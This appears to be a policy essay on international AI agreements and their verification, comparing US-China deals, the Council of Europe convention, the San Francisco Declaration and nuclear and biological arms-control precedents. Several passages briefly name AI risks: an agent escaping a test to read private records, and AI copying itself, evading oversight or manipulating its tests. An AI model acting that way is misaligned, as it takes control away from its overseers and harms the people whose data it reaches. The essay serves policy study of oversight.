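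Verification research does well because its purpose is to confirm a claim somebody has already made. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training data. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model could reveal a valuable secret. If the developer names a dataset and the inspector only confirms or refutes that the model was trained on it, the inspector learns much less. The Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle, letting members fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

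Designing a verification method together also gives both sides more reason to trust it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988, when each measured a nuclear test at the other's site to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of explosions.

Verification research still has dangers. Designing a secure chip together may require detailed knowledge of existing chips, which both governments guard. A partner might also build in a backdoor that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would probably catch some backdoors, but a state that found one might keep quiet about it.

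Protocols are written rules for good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and states can draft them from knowledge they already share. Bucknall and colleagues say that a protocol for reporting incidents would need to settle how serious an incident must be before it is reported, who should be told and what information to pass on. The US-China channel lacks these details. The danger with protocols is that governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

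Shared infrastructure is harder because computers and software built for safety research can also be used for other research. Joint evaluations can require classified knowledge about weapons. But the boundaries between these areas are loose, so the ranking is only approximate. For example, a common protocol for testing biological risks would need far more sensitive knowledge than a shared program for running harmless tests.

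The ranking rests on the judgement of the paper's contributors, who did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. It also applies to research rather than to inspection. American and Chinese engineers could design a reliable power meter for data centres, and both governments could still refuse to install it. But the governments would have a tested tool if they changed their minds, and the work would reveal few of their secrets.

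### The Council of Europe convention

One of the five agreements is a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Parties to the treaty must make sure their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions.

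The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but ratification is hard to imagine because the Trump administration dislikes global AI rules.

The negotiators won this support by including several exemptions in Article 3. The treaty doesn't cover national defence. A party also doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition might cover an agent that escapes from a test and reads private records.

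The treaty's duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". This choice accommodated the United States and other governments that didn't want a treaty to regulate their companies directly.

Governments check their own compliance with the convention. Each must have a domestic oversight body and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The convention doesn't provide for foreign inspection of AI systems, and a party can leave on three months' notice. It creates legal duties, but these weaknesses leave it well short of the fifth level of commitment.

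Ratification has been slower than signing. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it still lacked them a year after it opened for signature.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The newest of the five, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, protects AI technology from outsiders. Ten governments signed it in November 2026 within the US-led supply chain partnership Pax Silica: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They want to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

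Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) says the declaration's signatories propose closer coordination on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. They will coordinate through five working groups, and the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026)). The declaration concerns who can obtain AI technology, so a government could carry out all of it without testing any models for safety.

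The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 Pax Silica members in June, but 11 of them, including Germany, the EU and the Netherlands, did not sign the declaration. The Dutch absence is awkward because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most of those chips, did not sign either, although Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts it as part of the group. Bean notes that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

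Little has happened yet. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but says it is unclear how the United States would finance or monitor them. If the cargo project goes ahead, it would be a form of verification, but of shipments rather than AI systems.

Singapore signed, but the new American licence requirements on chips, which took effect the same week, still applied to it. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten governments of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

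### A modest text that the major powers refused

Governments do not always accept agreements that are voluntary and require little of them. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

The document was non-binding and required no inspections. It set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, careful testing, and training for the people who use the systems. Governments would share information about their national oversight only where their security allowed it.

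The United States and China had both accepted something similar before, when they endorsed a call to action at the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023. The United States backed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would like responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its rivals move ahead. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model. A government that kept a general promise to test weapons carefully could slow its own programme while a rival continued at full speed, and nobody could check whether the rival was keeping the same promise.

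The principles can't have been the whole problem, though. Nine months after both governments declined the A Coruña text, Trump and Xi agreed, by Bessent's account, on human involvement in military decisions, which was close to the centre of that text. In Shenzhen they could agree on one sentence directly with the rival they cared about, whereas the A Coruña text would have committed them to 20 principles that other governments had helped to write and could later quote against them.

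### Comparing the cases

The levels below are the five steps from a shared statement to a binding limit with verification.

| Case | Level of commitment | Outside access required | Effect on relative advantage | Shared threat | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | 1 | None | Almost none | Accidental nuclear war | Reputation only |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | 2, once it operates | None | Small, since each side chooses what to report | An accident that looks like an attack | Loss of warnings |
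| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | 1, by scientists | None | Small | Misuse and loss of control | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 2, with legal duties | None | Small, given the exemptions | Harm to rights and democracy | Three months' notice |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | 1, with working groups | None | Meant to favour the signatories over outsiders | Loss of technology to rivals | Possibly worse relations with Washington |
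| REAIM, 2026 (refused by the US and China) | 1 | None | Uncertain; could slow weapons programmes | Accidents and escalation in war | Reputation only |

None of the six agreements in the table required outside access, so the table can't be used to judge how much difference access makes. The evidence on that is that governments have signed many texts at the first two levels but no AI agreement between rivals at the fourth or fifth, as the transparency-security trade-off would predict.

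How easy an agreement is to leave doesn't explain which ones succeeded either. REAIM would have been as easy to abandon as the nuclear statement, and the convention, which is the hardest of the six to leave, attracted American and European signatures. Shared danger is also a weak explanation by itself, because military accidents threaten every country that refused the REAIM text.

The effect on relative advantage better explains which agreements succeed. The nuclear statement and the incident channel barely change the balance between the United States and China. The Council of Europe's exemptions keep the treaty away from the military and intelligence work where governments compete hardest. The San Francisco Declaration is the exception, since its signatories expect to gain at the expense of countries outside the agreement. Partners can agree to shift the balance of power in their favour,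 but rivals have so far signed only agreements that leave it largely unchanged.

An agreement's strength also depends on how tempted governments are to break it. The nuclear promise is probably the strongest of the five, even though it has no enforcement, because neither government wants to break it. The incident channel is more fragile because a government may well want to hide an embarrassing accident, especially if the company responsible also works for its armed forces.

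Domestic politics explains some of the remaining differences. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe treaty and gave the American endorsement in Seoul, while the Trump administration refused in A Coruña, though both faced much the same technology and the same rival. But Trump agreed to the incident channel, so his dislike of global rules doesn't extend to every deal with China.

Six cases are too few to test these explanations properly. If a researcher compared the cases on 20 unrelated features, each as likely as not to be present in any one case, there would be a 27% chance that at least one feature appeared in all five successes but not in the failure by chance. The cases also aren't independent, since two are deals between the same two governments and the United States was involved in nearly all of them. Governments seldom announce talks that collapse in private, so some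 unknown failures may have had the same features as the successes.

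## Do narrow agreements lead to verification or replace it?

The United States and the Soviet Union also started with arms control agreements that required little of them. Some of these led to inspections, while others stayed weak for decades. Supporters of the narrow AI agreements expect them to grow stronger, as some of those did. Critics worry that governments will sign a weak text, take credit for it and do nothing more.

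### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each side was to monitor the other from a distance, mostly by recording seismic waves from the explosions. By the mid-1980s the US Senate still hadn't approved the treaty, and the Reagan administration was saying that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

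Part of the dispute was about geology. The hard rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, where American scientists had learned to convert magnitudes into explosive yields. As a rough rule, a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.8 to the magnitude. If the harder rock adds 0.4, the Nevada conversion makes a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of 150 × 10^(0.4 ÷ 0.8), or about 470 kilotons.

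The two governments tried to settle the matter by measuring the yield of each other's bombs. Soviet scientists attended an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans attended a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans favoured a method that used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments measured how quickly the cable shortened, which revealed the yield. This avoided the problem with distant signals, but it meant letting foreigners work beside a nuclear device. The Soviet side preferred seismic methods, so the teams tried both.

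In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty that let each country take measurements on site at any of the other's nuclear tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the Americans never got to use the new rules there.

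*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* credits the experiment with helping later arms control agreements. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* presents it as a model for AI, though Amodo builds verification hardware and would benefit if governments agreed.

The experiment showed that rivals could test an intrusive method together and then write it into a treaty, but political conditions were already favourable. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and had already accepted inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty. Reagan's officials had said they wanted better verification before the Senate approved the test limit, so a good result could help secure that approval. Private scientists had also gone first, in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk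 with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

Most importantly, the two governments already had a limit of 150 kilotons. They disagreed about whether a test had exceeded it, and a better instrument could help answer that. American and Chinese engineers could calibrate a power meter for data centres together next year, but their governments have not agreed on any limit that the meter could be used to check.

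### How nuclear safeguards grew

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is the usual example of a weak institution that became stronger. Belfield uses it to argue that an international AI agency could start small. The IAEA dates from 1957, and its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, and governments agreed on the model for the modern inspections in the early 1970s.

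Those inspections concentrated on material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to ones they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 states have since brought it into force. The agency's powers did grow, but it took 40 years and a serious failure.

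It also depended on a bargain that let states import nuclear technology if they accepted inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they did not have to open their own weapons sites. An AI agency modelled on this arrangement might end up inspecting Brazil and the Netherlands thoroughly while the United States and China chose which of their own data centres to show it.

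The IAEA's methods may be easier to copy than its bargain. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and what it learns elsewhere, including from public sources and other governments, so a false declaration has to match all of this information to go unnoticed.

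Krawec discusses three tools in detail. The easiest to copy is a database of public information. The IAEA refreshes its version twice a day with news, research papers and social media posts, and independent researchers could build one for AI without permission. Voluntary reporting, such as a company disclosing how much compute it used, is harder because it requires companies to cooperate. Full hardware inventories are the least feasible for now, because somebody would need the power to demand them. The tools that need the least consent also give the weakest proof. A public database would help an inspector decide what to ask, but a secret training run might leave no trace in it.

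### Why good compliance can be a bad sign

In the early 1990s, many scholars of international law were encouraged by how often states kept their agreements. They thought that most violations came from unclear rules or a lack of resources, and that punishment mattered fairly little.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disagreed in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that states mostly sign agreements they already intend to keep. They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements usually give states more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. Near-perfect compliance without enforcement may only mean that the agreements required little change.

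Suppose 20 AI companies each test half of their new models before release. If they all promise to test at least half, compliance is 100% but nobody tests an extra model. Suppose instead that they all promise to test every model, and 12 do so while the other eight still test half. Compliance falls to 60%, but the share of models tested rises from 50% to 80%, assuming the companies release equal numbers of models, so the second promise does more good.

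On this measure, the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is very shallow, at least for the United States, which already had the same policy. The US-China incident channel could be deeper, because governments don't normally tell a rival about their companies' accidents. But nobody can measure its depth until one side uses it to send a warning it would rather have kept quiet.

The argument has limits, because a promise that changes nothing today may prevent something later, such as a future president's decision to automate a nuclear launch. Shallow agreements can also become deeper, as nuclear safeguards did. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that cooperation can grow, but expected that enforcement would have to grow with it. None of the narrow AI agreements includes a plan for adding enforcement.

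### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, to hide much of the work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned more from a defector in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

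Inspections might not have prevented this, because the Soviet government would probably have refused to sign a treaty that included them. It is more troubling that governments still didn't add a verification system after learning that the convention had failed to stop an enormous violation. They spent years negotiating a protocol before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Belfield notes that American pharmaceutical companies had lobbied against a protocol in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

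The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere shows another way a partial agreement can hinder a stronger one. Negotiators had wanted to ban all tests but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow to check for underground ones. They left underground tests out of the treaty, since each side could detect the other kinds without inspections. Public concern, much of it about radioactive fallout, faded once the tests moved underground. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

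Efforts to ban chemical weapons went better, and the biological convention may have helped a little. Diplomats had split the two subjects because a biological ban looked easier to agree on, and in return the signatories promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. Those negotiations took two more decades, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 included inspections of both military and industrial sites. Chemical companies took part in trial inspections before the treaty was finished, which helped the negotiators find rules that protected trade secrets.

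| Promise | Year agreed | When states agreed to inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nuclear tests below 150 kilotons | 1974 | 1990 |
| Keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons | 1968 | Early 1970s, with wider access from 1997 |
| Give up biological weapons | 1972 | Never |
| Give up chemical weapons | 1993 | 1993 |

In the three cases that led to inspections, inspectors had a definite promise to check. The biological convention also had one but didn't lead to inspections, so a clear promise isn't enough, though inspections seem hard to achieve without one. The AI agreements signed so far mostly lack such a promise. They set no maximum size for a training run and list no forbidden capabilities, so a suspicious government would have trouble saying which promise its rival had broken.

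### Which precedent fits AI?

AI hardware looks most like nuclear technology. Belfield compares training a frontier model to enriching uranium, since both need rare and expensive equipment. He writes that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies. If those companies cooperate, a registry of new chips could be close to complete.

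The comparison becomes weaker once training is over, because two countries can hold copies of the same model weights but not the same kilogram of enriched uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the size of frontier models, which can reach terabytes, may make copying somewhat easier to detect than theft of smaller files. Still, a two-terabyte model would take less than half an hour to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. In this respect a model is more like a strain of anthrax, which someone can carry out in a small tube and grow again elsewhere.

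Measurement is another difficulty. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could use a radiation detector to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can check such physical measurements against objective standards, but that AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful outcome in advance. Inspectors of biological facilities have a similar problem, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon.

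Every precedent is a weaker guide for AI because the technology changes so quickly. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests still made sense in 1990 because inspectors could still measure a bomb's energy in kilotons. AI developers keep learning to do more with less compute, so an AI limit that went sixteen years without inspection would probably be useless by the time inspectors arrived.

Private ownership could help or hinder verification. Drug and chemical companies both had trade secrets to protect, but drug companies opposed inspections while chemical companies helped design them. AI companies have so far behaved more like the chemical companies, at least in public. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to host outside evaluators, and many of their staff want governments to develop verification.

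Relying on a single precedent is probably a mistake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that found no perfect match. Nuclear safeguards are a reasonable guide to counting chips, and the Biological Weapons Convention is a good warning against depending on promises about finished models.

### Building the tools first

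On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

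The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" but that companies and countries face too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

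A report from the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that brings together Chinese and Western scientists, took a similar approach in November. Shih and colleagues, who include several Chinese researchers, looked at how the United States and China could check each other's safety commitments. They describe three approaches that are meant to complement one another:

- Oversight-based verification, which broadly means relying on people such as inspectors and auditors.
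- Proof-based verification, which broadly means using technical evidence, such as a cryptographic record, that an outsider can check.
- Infrastructure-based verification, which broadly means monitoring the chips and data centres that AI runs on.

One approach may make up for a weakness in another. For example, hardware monitoring may reveal computation that nobody submitted for proof, and an auditor can then ask about it.

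Shih and colleagues say that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. They also discuss how to do the research so that both sides trust the results, which matters because neither government is likely to install a device that only the other side's engineers understand.

The report is a modest sign of progress. Its contributors are researchers who can't commit their governments to anything, as was true of the scientists who took seismometers to Semipalatinsk. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the Safe AI Forum's dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, and credits those conferences with influencing several arms control treaties. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in China, argues that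 cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. So the idea has some support in both countries, although Dong is not an official.

Engineers have started to build the equipment. Amodo is working on a pilot that copies network traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs some of the computation to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes the results, including failures. These projects are useful, but Amodo's pilot covers one rack, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips.

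David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that governments could enforce a pause today by shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better verification tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work. Governments would then give up much less by signing an agreement, so they would be more likely to sign one.

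It is doubtful that governments are holding back because they lack the tools. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya supports the research but reports no clear consensus on how far tested, ready-to-use equipment would change political decisions. The United States opposes global governance of AI in principle, and nobody has shown that a better network tap would change its position. In the 1980s, by contrast, American officials named verification as their main objection to the test limit.

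Governments could use a long research programme as an excuse for delay, funding more pilots while saying they will discuss limits when the technology is ready. They could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which promise the equipment is meant to check. Amodo says that developers of these tools need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one.

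### Starting with a coalition

Belfield would begin with countries that already cooperate. His proposed agency would have two jobs, like the IAEA. It would set and monitor safety standards, and it would help members get access to AI and its benefits. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would limit exports of the most advanced chips to countries the agency had found to be following the standards.

This gives countries a practical reason to join. Advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't buy a large stock and then leave. Belfield expects the restrictions to cover less than 1% of high-end chips, which would spare most of the computer industry. He thinks the first members would probably be American allies and not include China, because of export controls, fears of Chinese espionage and hostility between the US and China.

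Some theory supports him. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group can reach a deeper agreement by starting with the states most committed to deep cooperation and admitting others gradually than by including everybody from the start. The least enthusiastic states then join rules that already exist, instead of weakening the draft.

Belfield admits that the plan would encourage smuggling and push countries to make their own chips. It could also anger importers such as the United Arab Emirates, and it might look like another attempt to hold China back. He replies that existing export controls cut China off, whereas his agreement would offer a way to get chips by accepting inspections.

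Enforcement is a more immediate worry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. These checks could all start within about a year and might later help monitor an international agreement. But the US export control agency has a small budget and outdated technology, according to IAPS, the think tank that published the study. Even the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the agency for 2027 would not fully solve the problem. IAPS therefore expects the most workable checks to rely heavily on private companies.

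The United States is the bigger problem, because American companies train many of the world's most capable models and a serious agency would have to inspect them before almost anybody else. The other members couldn't threaten to withhold American-designed chips from America. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control essential parts of the supply chain, but they rely on the United States for their defence. Without American consent, the coalition could check smaller developers but would miss much of the most advanced work. The San Francisco Declaration suggests that the US government likes coalitions that protect its technology, but not that it would join one that inspects its laboratories.

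### Designing a pact that doesn't rely on trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, would include China in an agreement and assume from the start that it and the United States will distrust each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she suggests that the two countries leave out subjects such as privacy, censorship and military use, and agree only on a few catastrophes that neither wants. These include AI systems copying themselves without permission, evading oversight or making biological attacks easier.

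The two countries would also agree on warning signs and how to respond to them. These might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing. Developers would then have to slow or pause certain work before the danger arrived. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect. She wants to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that both sides prefer to comply.

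Her background helps explain the approach. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its standards aren't a treaty, but members review one another's laws and publish a list of countries that fall short. Banks treat the listed countries as riskier, which can cost those countries a lot of money. The United States and China are both members, so they already accept outside reviews of a sensitive area.

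A pact about warning signs is the most practical of the proposals in one important way: it would contain definite promises, which the existing agreements lack, without needing a permanent limit on AI progress. It could start with fairly mild responses, such as a duty to tell the other side.

But the warning signs are inside the companies. An outsider can notice a new data centre, but has no obvious way to learn how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI, or whether a model has been manipulating its tests. China and the United States would each need access to the other's laboratories to confirm that no warning had appeared, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security.

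Deterring cheating with penalties is difficult too. In the earlier worked example, a state gained 30 by cheating and lost 60 if caught. Now suppose a state thinks a secret project to build self-improving AI would be worth 300. Even if inspectors were certain to discover the project, the state would come out 240 ahead unless they acted early enough to stop it. The FATF's sanctions work mainly on countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them, which is not true of the United States or China.

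### Negotiating a full limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that smaller steps would leave the main danger in place. They fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, so they propose halting progress towards such AI until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would run the council leading the agreement and press other countries to join.

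The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². A developer using the chip from the earlier calculation could reach the upper threshold in 96 days with 300 chips, or the lower one in the same time with three. The upper threshold is a hundredth of the Californian one and below the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Existing models could stay in use.

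To enforce this, governments would find existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. They would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and use interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. If a country refused to join and continued its project, members could impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the project.

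Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, delay useful technology, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some new opportunities for authoritarian governments. But they argue that partial restraint wouldn't last. They estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would probably catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

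They think the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but detection at this scale would be demanding. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips as detectable, but says this figure rests on a single analysis. A site that size could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and one too small to detect could do it in a few months. The draft therefore depends on collecting nearly all advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* also does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise before technical ones.

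The weakest premise is political will, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge doesn't exist yet. They hope leaders will change their minds as they learn more about the danger, and want a draft ready for that moment. They don't reject small steps altogether, since they also describe stages leading up to the full agreement. They judge a small step by whether it makes the final limit easier to reach. A chip registry would do that, but a general declaration in favour of trustworthy AI would not.

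A disaster could quickly create the political will for verification, as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme did for the Additional Protocol. It could also make cooperation harder, for example if governments blamed each other. Governments failed to strengthen the biological weapons treaty even after the Soviet weapons scandal gave them an excellent reason to do so.

### Do the strategies get in each other's way?

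Developing verification tools fits with all the other plans, since each would need them. It also gives the US and China something concrete to work on in their existing dialogue. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

A chip coalition is harder to combine with joint work. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that the United States should keep talks narrow while putting maximum pressure on China through export controls. On this view, the pressure makes serious negotiation possible later. This might work, because China has a strong interest in better chips. But pressure would also give Chinese officials more reason to keep their engineers away from any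 joint experiment.

American pressure would be more useful for verification if it came with an offer, such as a set number of chips in return for opening a particular data centre. The IAEA's bargain worked in a similar way. A country that expects the chip controls to stay in place regardless of what it does has little reason to let inspectors in.

Even if China were willing, it would need somebody to run its side. Several ministries, the security services and the army all have an interest in AI policy, but China lacks a frontier-AI evaluator with clear authority, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Asia Society expects at least one to two years of work to produce a flexible set of technical and political channels rather than a single arms control treaty. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union could each send a team that had spent decades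 measuring nuclear explosions, whereas the United States and China would first have to decide whom to send.
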